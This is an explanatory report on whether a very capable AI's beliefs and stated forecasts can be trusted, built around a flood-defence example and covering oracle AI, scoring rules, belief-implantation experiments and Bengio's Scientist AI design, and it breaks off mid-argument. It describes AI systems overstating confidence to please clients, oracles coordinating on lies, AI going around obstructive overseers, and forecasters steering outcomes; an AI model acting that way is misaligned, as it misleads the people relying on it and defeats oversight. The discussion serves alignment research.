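# Can a very capable AI's beliefs be made accurate enough to trust the plans it states?

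## What it takes to trust a plan that a machine proposes

When an AI system recommends a course of action to a company or a government, its advice rests on predictions about what will happen if they follow it. People usually consult a system more capable than themselves because they could not work out the answer, so they are often poorly equipped to check it. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a system's predictions can be made accurate enough to rely on, especially predictions about events decades away. Some expect contact with reality to correct a capable system's errors. Others hope to build a predictor that has no stake in its answers. Some think the beliefs that matter most cannot be checked, and others want people to examine the system's model or argument for themselves.

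A *stated plan* is the set of actions a system proposes, together with its stated predictions of their results. Suppose a coastal city asks an AI system how to protect itself from flooding. The system compares several thousand designs of walls, pumps and storm gates, and recommends one. Its stated predictions are that the gates will pass a closing test next month, costs will stay within budget for two years, and the city will not flood for eighty years.

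Each of these claims is a *conditional forecast*, a prediction of what happens if someone takes a given action. In all three, the action is the city adopting this design. The claims differ in their *horizon*, the time between a forecast and the date on which people learn its outcome. If the council waits a month before signing the contract, it will learn whether the claim about the gates is right. It cannot wait eighty years, and the eighty-year claim is the reason for spending the money at all. That claim depends on how far the sea rises, how fast the ground sinks, and whether future councils pay for maintenance.

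The recommendation also implies forecasts that the system may never state. When it recommends one design out of several thousand, it predicts that the others would serve the city worse. The city will build only one design, so nobody will see how the rest would have turned out.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had this kind of system in mind in 2012 when he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. He also wrote a short program to show how a far more general planner might work. It turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and picks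 the action with the best score. It then reports that action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, quoted the program in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* and pointed to four components that it leaves unexplained. The first works out what the user wants. The second is a *world model*, the part of a system, learned or written by hand, that predicts how the world changes and responds to actions. The third searches for a good plan without trying every action, since no real planner could try them all. The fourth explains the result to the user. In the flood case, a fault in any of these components could leave the city with a bad design and a persuasive report.

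### Four requirements

Before the city can rely on the report, four things have to hold.

The system's beliefs have to be accurate. From here on, a *belief* means whatever a system's internal workings treat as true or probable, whether or not the system says so. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious. If the world model underestimates how fast the ground under the city is sinking, the forecast of eighty dry years will be too confident, even if the system reports it honestly.

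The system's statements have to match its beliefs. A system might internally put the chance of eighty dry years at 60% but write 95%, perhaps because its training rewarded reports that clients liked.

The report must also include everything that would change the decision. If the recommended design kept the city dry by sending the water into the farming district next door, all three of the system's claims could be true, and the council would still have chosen differently had it known. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, argued that this requirement is almost the whole problem. His example is a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and returns two options, killing everyone and curing all diseases. Anyone can pick the right one from that list. But a real plan would be a long series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and no reader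 could tell from the steps where they lead, so people would be judging the system's summary of the plan.

So somebody has to define a good summary, and Armstrong thought the obvious definitions fail. If a summary counts as good when people in the future agree that it was, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree would score very well. People also cannot compare sample summaries and mark the better ones, because they do not know what is being summarised. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong rated as better than nothing. His argument assumes a system that searches very hard for whatever scores best. But people depend on summaries even without such a system, as a council does when it reads forty pages about a design with a million components.

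Finally, the system has to act as it said. This matters much more if the AI will operate the gates than if engineers build the defences and run them by hand, because part of the eighty-year forecast is then a forecast of the system's own later decisions. In an essay on a question from Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard predicting what an AI will do as more basic than giving it the right goals, since nobody can tell whether a system has the right goals without some idea of what it will do. They also suspect that such prediction is impossible for very intelligent systems. They start from the premise that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will come out before it has deliberated. If there were a fairly simple method for predicting whether such a system will behave safely, the system could run it on itself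 and learn the outcome in advance. That would contradict the premise, so by their argument no such method exists.

The premise is plausible, but the argument depends heavily on the word "certain". A city needs only a reliable probability of how the gates will behave in a storm in 2070, and people often give good probabilities for choices they have not yet made. The essay itself allows that an outside observer who knew enough about the mechanism could in principle predict a deliberation. The argument still gives a reason for caution about promises, because a system may report its intentions sincerely and be wrong about what it will do when the storm comes.

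Even a report that passes on all four counts may describe something that nobody should want. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was correct. Yudkowsky argued that a system built to value accurate predictions goes wrong differently from one built to value good outcomes, which might tell people something false because believing it would lead to a good outcome.

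The rest of this report is about the accuracy of a system's beliefs. Accuracy cannot be studied in isolation, because people mostly see the system's statements. If those statements differ from the beliefs, testing them is a poor way to test the beliefs. If the system also chooses which of its forecasts to mention, a run of correct ones may be weak evidence that the rest are accurate.

### Measuring accuracy

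A measure of accuracy for probabilistic forecasts has to allow for chance. A forecaster who gives the gates a 90% chance of passing has not necessarily made a mistake if they fail.

One measure is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is easy to achieve and can be useless on its own. Suppose 80 of 100 storm gates of various makes will pass a closing test. A forecaster who knows only this overall rate, the *base rate*, and answers "80%" for every gate is perfectly calibrated, but those answers don't help a buyer choose between gates.

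A second forecaster inspects the motors and hinges, then gives 80 of the gates a 95% chance of passing and the other 20 a 20% chance. In the first group 76 pass, and in the second 4 do. The calibration is again perfect, and the forecasts now distinguish the gates that will probably pass from those that probably won't. A third forecaster makes the same inspection but rounds the forecasts to 100% for the better group and 0% for the worse.

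The *Brier score* tells the three apart. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, *o* is the outcome and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. For the forecaster who always says 80%, each of the 80 gates that pass contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each of the 20 that fail contributes 0.8² = 0.64, so the score averages 0.16.

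| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 80% for every gate | Yes | 0.16 |
| Inspects the gates | 95% or 20% | Yes | 0.07 |
| Inspects, then rounds to certainty | 100% or 0% | No | 0.08 |

The overconfident inspector does much better than the calibrated forecaster who knows nothing about individual gates, with a Brier score of 0.08 against 0.16 (lower is better). The score has three parts. The base rate sets a starting level of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Sorting the gates into better and worse groups takes off 0.09 for both inspectors. Poor calibration adds a penalty, which is zero for the careful inspector and 0.01 for the overconfident one, who rounds. The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

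The city wants both qualities in its adviser. If the system gave every design the same chance of keeping the city dry, that figure might be perfectly calibrated but would give the council no reason to prefer one design to another. Measuring either quality also requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Closing tests provide hundreds, but the claim about eighty dry years provides only one, which is almost no evidence of whether 95% was the right number.

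### Oracles

One proposal for making very capable AI safe was to build a system that only answers questions. The problem of trusting a machine's answers developed through work on that proposal. Such a system is called an oracle AI, a name that the wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

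Bostrom took it up again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Ideally, he wrote, people could safely assume that an oracle's answers are "always accurate to the best of its ability". An oracle could meet that standard for its statements and still give wrong answers because its beliefs were wrong. The safeguards he suggested also mostly address deceit. One was to run several oracles with slightly different code and information, keep them from communicating, and show people an answer only when all of them agree. Oracles trying to mislead people would struggle to settle on the same lie, whereas the truth is an obvious answer to agree on. This does much less to prevent honest errors, because oracles that learned from similar records of past storms could all make the same wrong forecast without coordinating.

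Accuracy comes up later in the book, where Bostrom lists choices that the builders of a superintelligence would have to make. These include its goals, its rules for making decisions, its epistemology (the principles by which it weighs evidence), and ratification (whether people review its plans before they take effect).

To show how ratification might work, Bostrom imagined an oracle built only to forecast what a second, more powerful AI would do if people switched it on. The oracle could show pictures of the resulting future, give statistics on well-being, and offer biographies of typical inhabitants. If the future looked ruined, people could scrap the design. Bostrom saw drawbacks in this, since rival factions might accept a fair procedure more readily if they could not see its verdict in advance, and people who could adjust every detail might settle for a future designed around their present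 tastes. On balance he favoured allowing the preview but limiting reviewers to a few vetoes. But the preview is itself a set of forecasts by an AI, and his example assumes that the oracle was built correctly.

*Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, shows why that assumption matters. It describes a system that learns a model of the world from recorded observations, runs a proposed AI in a simulation based on that model, and lets the designers explore the result much as they would explore Google Earth. Hibbard explicitly says that the simulations need not be accurate. They show the future that the AI *predicts* will best satisfy its goals. This helps the designers catch bad goals, because if the AI intends to flood the farms, they will see flooded farms. It is much less useful for catching false beliefs, since a model that leaves out the sinking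 ground will not show the city flooding.

This is again a question of epistemology, which Bostrom treated in terms of a *prior*, the probabilities that a system assigns before it has seen any evidence. The system updates its prior on data by Bayes' rule, and the result is its *posterior*. Bostrom worried about a prior sound enough to make the system effective at nearly everything but wrong on one crucial point. His example was a prior that gives zero probability to an infinite universe. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor that reflects the evidence, so the probability would stay at zero no matter what astronomers found.

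Bostrom was more hopeful about milder flaws, because abundant evidence tends to reduce moderate differences between priors. Suppose one system gives even odds that the sea will rise fast and another gives it a 5% chance. Both then make three independent observations, each ten times as likely if the rise is fast. The first system's probability climbs to 99.9% and the second's to about 98%. A system that started at zero stays at zero. Bostrom concluded that builders need not get the prior exactly right, so long as they avoid one too extreme for the system to learn from experience. His reasoning depends on having enough informative observations. Every closing test teaches a system more about gates, but some of the observations that would distinguish a slow rise from a fast one may not arrive until long after the city has poured the concrete.

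## The view that reality corrects a capable system's beliefs

On one view, an AI system's beliefs will become accurate largely without special effort from its developers. A system that underestimates how fast the ground under a city is sinking will get next year's survey readings wrong. If its training penalises failed predictions, or if it learns from its own mistakes, the underestimate should shrink. A system could hardly become very capable while staying badly wrong about the world, because predicting the world is a large part of being capable. This view goes further than Bostrom's remark that abundant evidence evens out moderate differences between priors, because it implies that experience will also repair a faulty way of learning from evidence.

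### How a score corrects a forecaster

The correction is easiest to follow in a system that developers train only to forecast. They give it a question whose answer they already know, and it outputs a probability. A rule such as the Brier score sets the penalty. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly changes the system's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Developers repeat this many times.

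Where this leads depends on which answer earns the smallest penalty. Suppose an event has probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and the penalty is (1 − *p*)². Otherwise it is *p*². The expected penalty is therefore

$$L(p) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster has no control over *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive everywhere else, so the best answer is *q* itself. (This assumes that announcing the forecast does not change the probability of the event.)

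The result is about honesty if *q* is the forecaster's belief, and about accuracy if *q* is the real frequency. A system that believes a gate has a 60% chance of passing its test expects a penalty of 0.24 if it writes 60%, and about 0.36 if it writes 95%. A system that sincerely gives 95% to gates that pass 60% of the time also averages a penalty of about 0.36, and gradient descent pushes its forecasts down.

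The pressure is much weaker for rare events. Suppose a system puts a gate's chance of jamming at 0.1% when the real figure is 1%. The extra penalty averages 0.000081 per forecast, about 1,500 times smaller than in the previous example. The city might still care a great deal about a tenfold error. On the 99% of closings when the gate works, the overconfident forecast scores slightly better than the accurate one.

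### Beliefs and goals

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". He argued that questions about what the world is like have something close to a single answer, so training pushes very different systems towards it, but that goals have no such answer. A system can therefore pursue the wrong goal while predicting everything correctly and passing every test its developers give it. He gave the example of human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants and produced minds good enough to reach the Moon, but those minds never adopted leaving descendants as their overriding goal.

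*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives an example of each kind. Suppose flawed training data have taught a model that answers involving logarithms nearly always begin with a 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model has a reason to trace the error. Suppose instead that flawed data have given the model a desire to seem nice to people and make them dependent on it. The model may notice this about itself, but no simulation fails as a result, so whether it drops the desire depends on its other desires.

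Beren Millidge argued for nearly the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so a system's sense of what people want should carry over to new situations better than its abilities do. Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) and attributed part of it to different assumptions about how much AI systems will learn on their own rather than under supervision. The dispute is mainly about goals, and even if Millidge is right, the world still corrects beliefs in the way Yudkowsky described.

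### Why a false belief is hard to keep

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares developed the point about beliefs in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine developers who want an AI to believe that the Earth is flat. Training on the writings of flat-Earthers might work while the AI is weak. But the Earth's shape also affects how ships drop below the horizon, the lengths of shadows at different latitudes, and the distances between cities. An AI predicts well by noticing when such observations are inconsistent and looking for the reason. Physicists did the same with a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which helped Einstein see that Newton's theory was wrong. To protect the false belief, the developers would have to damage the machinery that makes the AI useful. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that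 a civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could build a good predictor with one such error, but they doubt that anyone could with today's methods.

They make this argument as a warning. Some people hope to control a dangerous AI by deceiving it, for instance by convincing it that it is in a simulation, and the flat-Earth case suggests that the deception would not last. They then extend the reasoning from prediction to action. Going around an obstructive overseer often gets a job done faster, and a system that is good at finding truths will discover this even if it was trained not to notice it.

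So showing that an adviser's beliefs are accurate doesn't show that its report can be trusted. An adviser that understands the coast very well probably also understands the council, including which numbers would get the contract signed.

### Does competence require accuracy?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that in one setting it does. They consider an agent in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can see, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Someone gives the agent goals that consist of up to *n* steps in sequence. Suppose that on every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable. Then its choices alone are enough to work out the probability *P* of each transition, with an error of at most

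$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent two goals and see which it pursues. A competent agent tends to pick the one it is likelier to achieve, so a series of well-chosen pairs narrows down the probability being estimated. For an agent that does as well as possible on goals of 101 steps, the formula gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points when the true probability is 50%. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the margin grows to 10 points, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have learned a lot about its world. In a small simulated world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a model with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals.

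The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.1%, the same 101-step agent's model could put it anywhere from zero to about 0.55%. An agent that looks highly competent could therefore have a model in which a gate that jams once in a thousand closings never jams. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal without learning the transition probabilities at all.

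A coastline doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions well either, since no agent can observe all of it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a related case in which the agent sees only its own history, so whatever it has learned about its situation must be in its memory. But the larger difficulty in applying the theorem to the flood defences is that it assumes a system is competent and derives the accuracy of the system's model from that. Before concluding that a system has an accurate model of the next eighty years, the city would have to know that the system is good at achieving eighty-year goals, and nobody has seen it achieve one.

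### Experiments with planted beliefs

Another way to test the view is to give a model a false belief and see whether it recovers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as fact. They then trained a language model on those documents, mixed with ordinary web text. One of the 24 false claims was that bakers normally use 450°F for cakes, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

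The models repeated the claims and also applied them when writing software and making rough estimates of related quantities. For most kinds of claim, they kept the false belief when the researchers told them they had just been trained on something false, and when a second AI argued against them over four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one chain of reasoning, a model acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice, then settled on 450°F anyway. Larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. The exceptions, which the models gave up much more easily, were mostly claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

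These results count against the simple hope that a more capable model will correct its errors by reasoning. They are less of a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose example was a belief connected to a thousand others. A belief about the temperature for baking a cake has few such connections, unlike a belief about gravity. The longer reasoning also gave the models no new contact with reality, since they couldn't bake a cake to test the belief. And the models were much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, with little training in questioning their own beliefs. Still, the error a city should fear is probably more like the one about cake, such as a plausible but wrong figure for subsidence that many reports repeat and little else in the training data contradicts.

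There is some evidence that planted falsehoods damage the beliefs around them. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes an experiment in which training on false facts blurred the difference between a model's internal representations of true and false statements. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on a single false fact lost some of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. They also trained one model to accept whatever claim its prompt contained. That model kept most of this ability but gave up the claims more readily when a user pushed back. This fits the warning by Yudkowsky and Soares that one lie makes an enemy of the truth. For someone relying on the system, though, a model that keeps its false belief and becomes less reliable elsewhere is worse than a sound model or one that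 corrects the belief.

### Epistemic efficiency

Even if correction works as well as its defenders hope, the system would still not know everything. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas in AI alignment, defines a standard its beliefs could still meet. A system is *epistemically efficient* relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led you to expect that and correct the estimate itself.

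Arbital compares this to the short-term prices of heavily traded shares. Prices often turn out to be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say beforehand whether a given price is too high or too low. Similarly, if the adviser is efficient relative to the city's engineers, they should not lower its forecast by ten points on the grounds that machines are overconfident, because the adviser would already have allowed for that.

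An efficient flood forecast can still be badly wrong, just as an efficient share price can halve overnight. Efficiency also depends on who is judging. A council that knows nothing about subsidence cannot predict the direction of anyone's errors about it, so even a mediocre forecaster can be efficient relative to that council. The council learns little from failing to find a flaw in the forecast unless it would have found one that was there.

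Share prices are also efficient because traders can profit from correcting errors, and this may not carry over to an AI's beliefs. A trader who spots an overpriced share can sell it short, which pushes the price down. Nobody can sell a particular house short, so a town can stay overpriced for years while plenty of people know it. The prices Arbital refers to come from traders who act on errors and soon learn whether they were right. Next month's closing test will likewise soon show whether a forecast of it was right. The forecast of eighty dry years is more like the price of a house, because an error in it could go uncorrected for years.

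A defender can reply that a superintelligence needs no traders, since it can apply any correction that occurs to it. One commenter on Arbital gave a short proof of this. A superintelligence would remove any bias it knew about, and it would be better than people at predicting its remaining errors, so people could never predict an error it had left in. The second premise is very close to the conclusion, and is easiest to defend for questions where the system has seen how its earlier answers turned out. Another commenter pointed out that most discussions concern systems smarter than people in some ways, but efficiency requires them to be at least as good as people in every way that matters to the question.

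### How many checks are enough

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that people who could not predict a single move by the chess program Stockfish can easily predict that it would beat them. They can be confident without understanding its reasoning because it has won so many finished games. A city might hope to trust its adviser on the same basis, and simple statistics can show roughly how long a record the adviser would need.

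Suppose that on each trial the system has a probability *f* of making a serious error, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *f*, the city needs a clean record long enough that a system with error rate *f* would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

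| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no errors | Time at one trial a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 months |
| 1% | 299 | 6 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 57 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 574 years |

A single error raises the number of trials needed to show an error rate below 1% from 299 to 473. AI systems can answer thousands of short-range questions in parallel, so the larger numbers of trials are not unrealistic where outcomes arrive quickly.

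Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. If the city acts on a thousand recommendations and each error means a repair, ten repairs may be acceptable. If any error could flood the city, 1% is far too high, because at least one error in a thousand recommendations is practically certain. Even at 0.01%, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. Thirty thousand trials without an error would show, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.01%, so the city still couldn't rule out a risk of almost one in ten.

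Correction comes too late if it has to wait for even one of the worst errors. *AGI Ruin* makes this point about systems powerful enough to kill everyone, since no one would be left to learn from the mistake. Developers have to collect their evidence from weaker systems or safer situations and trust that it holds in the dangerous one. Yudkowsky was writing mainly about goals, but the same problem applies to beliefs. Thirty thousand gate closings in calm weather would be very little evidence that a system's beliefs are accurate about a storm surge higher than any on record.

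The trials also have to be independent, and forecasts from one system often are not. If the system has misjudged how fast the sea is rising, it may be wrong about every harbour on the coast. With a correlation of only 0.1 between the errors on any two questions, 300 answers measure the average error rate about as precisely as 10 independent ones.

Engineers can approve a bridge without watching thousands of them stand because they have a theory that connects tests on steel and concrete to the behaviour of the whole bridge. The numbers in the table apply when a clean record is the only evidence, as it would be for a system whose workings nobody understands.

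### Beliefs that no score reaches

Critics of the view object that reality corrects only the beliefs that affect a prediction someone scores. Byrnes points out that mathematicians can use software to check a formal proof, but that no comparable check exists for macroeconomics, military strategy, law or moral philosophy. He still allows for progress in these fields, because people built most of mathematics without proof-checking software, by developing a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together, and he expects AI systems to acquire something similar. He argues that even the sciences depend heavily on this sense to determine which observations are worth making and what to conclude from them. But the sense can be mistaken, and a model that wrongly finds 450°F plausible will still find it plausible on reflection.

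Defenders reply that a capable system uses one world model for all its questions, whether or not anyone scores the answers. It uses the same estimate of subsidence to forecast next year's survey and to forecast eighty years ahead, so correcting the estimate for the short forecast also corrects it for the long one. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this reply some support. Their proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of simple goals. They can recover a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices on those goals, and a planner could then use that model for untested goals.

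Current language models are less unified than the reply assumes. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe a false inverse-cube law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A test with only one of these kinds of question would have missed the inconsistency.

Even a fully unified model can contain parts that no score has tested. Two models of an ice sheet might predict the same measurements until 2035 but differ by a metre in their sea-level forecasts for 2100. Scores up to 2035 could not distinguish them, so training would settle on one for some other reason, such as its simplicity. The reply is strongest where a distant forecast depends on the same beliefs as the near ones. Tide gauges and ground surveys test the system's estimate of subsidence every year, but not its belief that councils in the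 2070s will pay to maintain the gates.

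## The view that a predictor can be built with no stake in its answers

A forecaster can keep both ice-sheet models, weight each by how plausible the evidence makes it, and average their forecasts. The result is a posterior, and nothing in the calculation depends on which future would be preferable. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to build a very capable AI whose answers come only from this kind of calculation. He calls the design Scientist AI, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

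Bengio thinks current training gives AI systems a stake in what they say. Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing, much of which comes from people pursuing goals. They then reward it for answers that people approve of. A model that has learned to please may tell a council what it wants to hear about its sea wall. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared the predictor he wants to a good physics simulator, which would have no preference about how things turn out.

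### An earlier plan

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) had already asked how people could safely use a powerful system that only predicts. They treat a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" will show. The cameras are whatever process collected the model's training text. People steer the model by giving it one observation and asking what else the cameras would record. For example, a city could supply the title page of an engineering review dated 2106, and the model would write the review.

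Prompting a model with the title of a future review only gives access to observations. The model predicts the text of the review, which could be wrong about whether the city stayed dry. It might also write what someone today would put under that title. Hubinger and colleagues found hints of this in models of the GPT-3.5 generation. One model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100.

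Developers could train a model on text in date order, so that it always has to predict what comes next. But most of its practice would then cover very short intervals, and Hubinger and colleagues were less sure that the skill would extend to long ones. Predicting the real future is also dangerous because an AI might write the review of 2106. If that AI had bad intentions, an accurate predictor would reproduce its misleading text. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommended asking the model to predict the work of humans in a world without such AIs.

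### From sources to probabilities

Bengio's design lets people ask about the flood itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed combining a world model that produces theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The proposal contained no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplied the mathematics and a more detailed design.

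The design begins by labelling each record in the training data as a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a claim and is stored with details of who made it, where and when. A tide-gauge reading would go in as a fact. A consultant's estimate of subsidence would go in as "this consultant wrote in 2024 that the ground sinks two millimetres a year", which is true even if the estimate was wrong.

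The system then treats the truth of the claim as a *latent variable*, something it cannot observe but can estimate from what it does observe. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the consultant's figure is right, and estimates that a consultant would publish that figure 80% of the time if it were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong. One report raises the probability to 73%. Ten independent reports raise it above 99.99%. If nine of the ten copied the first, the probability stays at 73%.

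The experiments with planted beliefs showed that a model trained to imitate documents will repeat a wrong figure if enough documents contain it. A Scientist AI addresses this weakness because it would have to explain why the documents contain the figure, and one possible explanation is that some copied it from others. It could still misjudge how much copying went on.

The central component is the predictor, *Q*, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. Its developers train it towards the posterior

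$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context, *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* labelled records and *P*₀ is the prior. The training penalty reaches zero only when all of *Q*'s answers match *P*ₙ. Such answers can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call them honest because they depend on the prior and the data, not on any effects the answers might have.

Some questions are too hard for a single pass through the network, so a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements. For the flood forecast, one might be "councils after 2070 will maintain the gates". If *Q* gives that statement 90%, and puts the chance of eighty dry years at 97% if it is true and 40% if it is false, the combined forecast is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 91%. The council can see that most of the remaining risk comes from future neglect. In practice the system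 would average over several sets of such statements. During training, whenever the Explainer accounts for somebody's claim, it has to include the possibility that the claim was made because it is true.

Finally, ordinary software decides whether to release the answer. It uses *Q* to estimate how likely some specified harm is if people see the answer and if they do not. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds, so a rise in risk from 1% to 2% counts far more than a rise from 50% to 51%. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a recipe will produce a deadly toxin. *Q* estimates a 55% chance that it will, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number will lead to harm, so the software returns no prediction.

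This safeguard assumes that silence is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some situations would need a different rule. For example, a city might be waiting to hear whether to evacuate before a storm.

### Training without consequences

A forecaster that can influence events can improve its record by making its predictions come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then throws the game. An AI system rewarded when its released forecasts came true would have a similar incentive.

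*Consequence-invariant training* is meant to remove the predictor's stake in its answers. The developers fix the dataset before a training run starts, and they never reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor, *Q*, for what its answers caused or are expected to cause. Releasing five versions and keeping the one whose forecasts proved most accurate would break this rule. The developers may still add the outcomes to a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary records. *Q* can therefore learn from records of what happened, but never from scores on forecasts it released.

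The rule doesn't stop *Q* from predicting consequences. The council can ask how house prices will change if it publishes the flood forecast, and *Q* should answer accurately. *Q* should have no incentive to distort the forecast to move house prices.

The formal definition covers swaps between futures that the prior treats as equally likely, and requires training to treat the swapped versions alike. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a point that moves left or right along a line at random, with odds that partly depend on the released forecast. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. A predictor that respects this symmetry can't steer the point from wherever it is to a spot five steps right of the centre. Any pull towards that spot would come with an equal pull, on the other side of the centre, towards the spot five steps left. The predictor could still steer the point to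 the centre, which stays in place when left and right are swapped.

So the definition rules out some kinds of steering and permits others, depending on the prior's symmetries. Bengio and colleagues also say that the property would be hard to confirm from a system's behaviour, and that more work is needed to establish exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain rule about rewards.

### What the accuracy claims establish

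The main accuracy claim is that, with enough computation, the share of questions on which *Q* makes a confident error falls towards zero. Bengio and colleagues define a confident error by comparing *Q* with *P*ₙ. With a margin *ρ* of 10%, for example, *Q* makes a confident error if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when *P*ₙ assigns it less than 90%, or below 5% when *P*ₙ assigns it more than 10%.

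The proof is a few lines long. Every such error requires a gap of more than five percentage points between *Q* and *P*ₙ. The paper assumes that, as training continues, gaps of any fixed size become rare on the questions people ask. If so, confident errors become rare too. The only hard part is justifying this assumption about how well a real training process would work.

The result also concerns the share of questions on which *Q* is badly overconfident, and some questions matter more than others. Suppose the city asks 10,000 questions about gate closings and one about the next eighty years. If *Q* were badly overconfident about the eighty years and right about everything else, its failure rate would be about 0.01%. Bengio and colleagues compare the remaining errors to the failures of well-established scientific theories when experiments reached new conditions. An eighty-year forecast may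 well involve new conditions.

A forecast of a flood is neither true nor false today, so it is unclear what a confident answer about it would be. In his talk, Bengio proposed asking about the probability instead. "The posterior chance of eighty dry years is between 90% and 95%" is a mathematical statement about *P*ₙ that is already true or false. If *Q*'s estimate is 93% and its error is known to be at most two points, the statement is true. He described the resulting guarantee as lopsided, because the system might fail to reveal something it could have worked out, but people could trust it when it was confident.

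They could do so only if the words kept their meaning. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the danger that the latent variables would drift in meaning. "The city floods" might come to stand for "people believe that the city has flooded", and *Q* would then be a human simulator, which reports what a human observer would believe, instead of a direct translator, which reports what the model believes. The 2026 paper argues that a drifted meaning would fit the data worse, because the same variable has to explain measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictions. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a premise to test in experiments.

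### The safety bound

Even if the training target has no goals, the network that comes out of training might. The paper's central theorem limits the probability of this at every stage of training:

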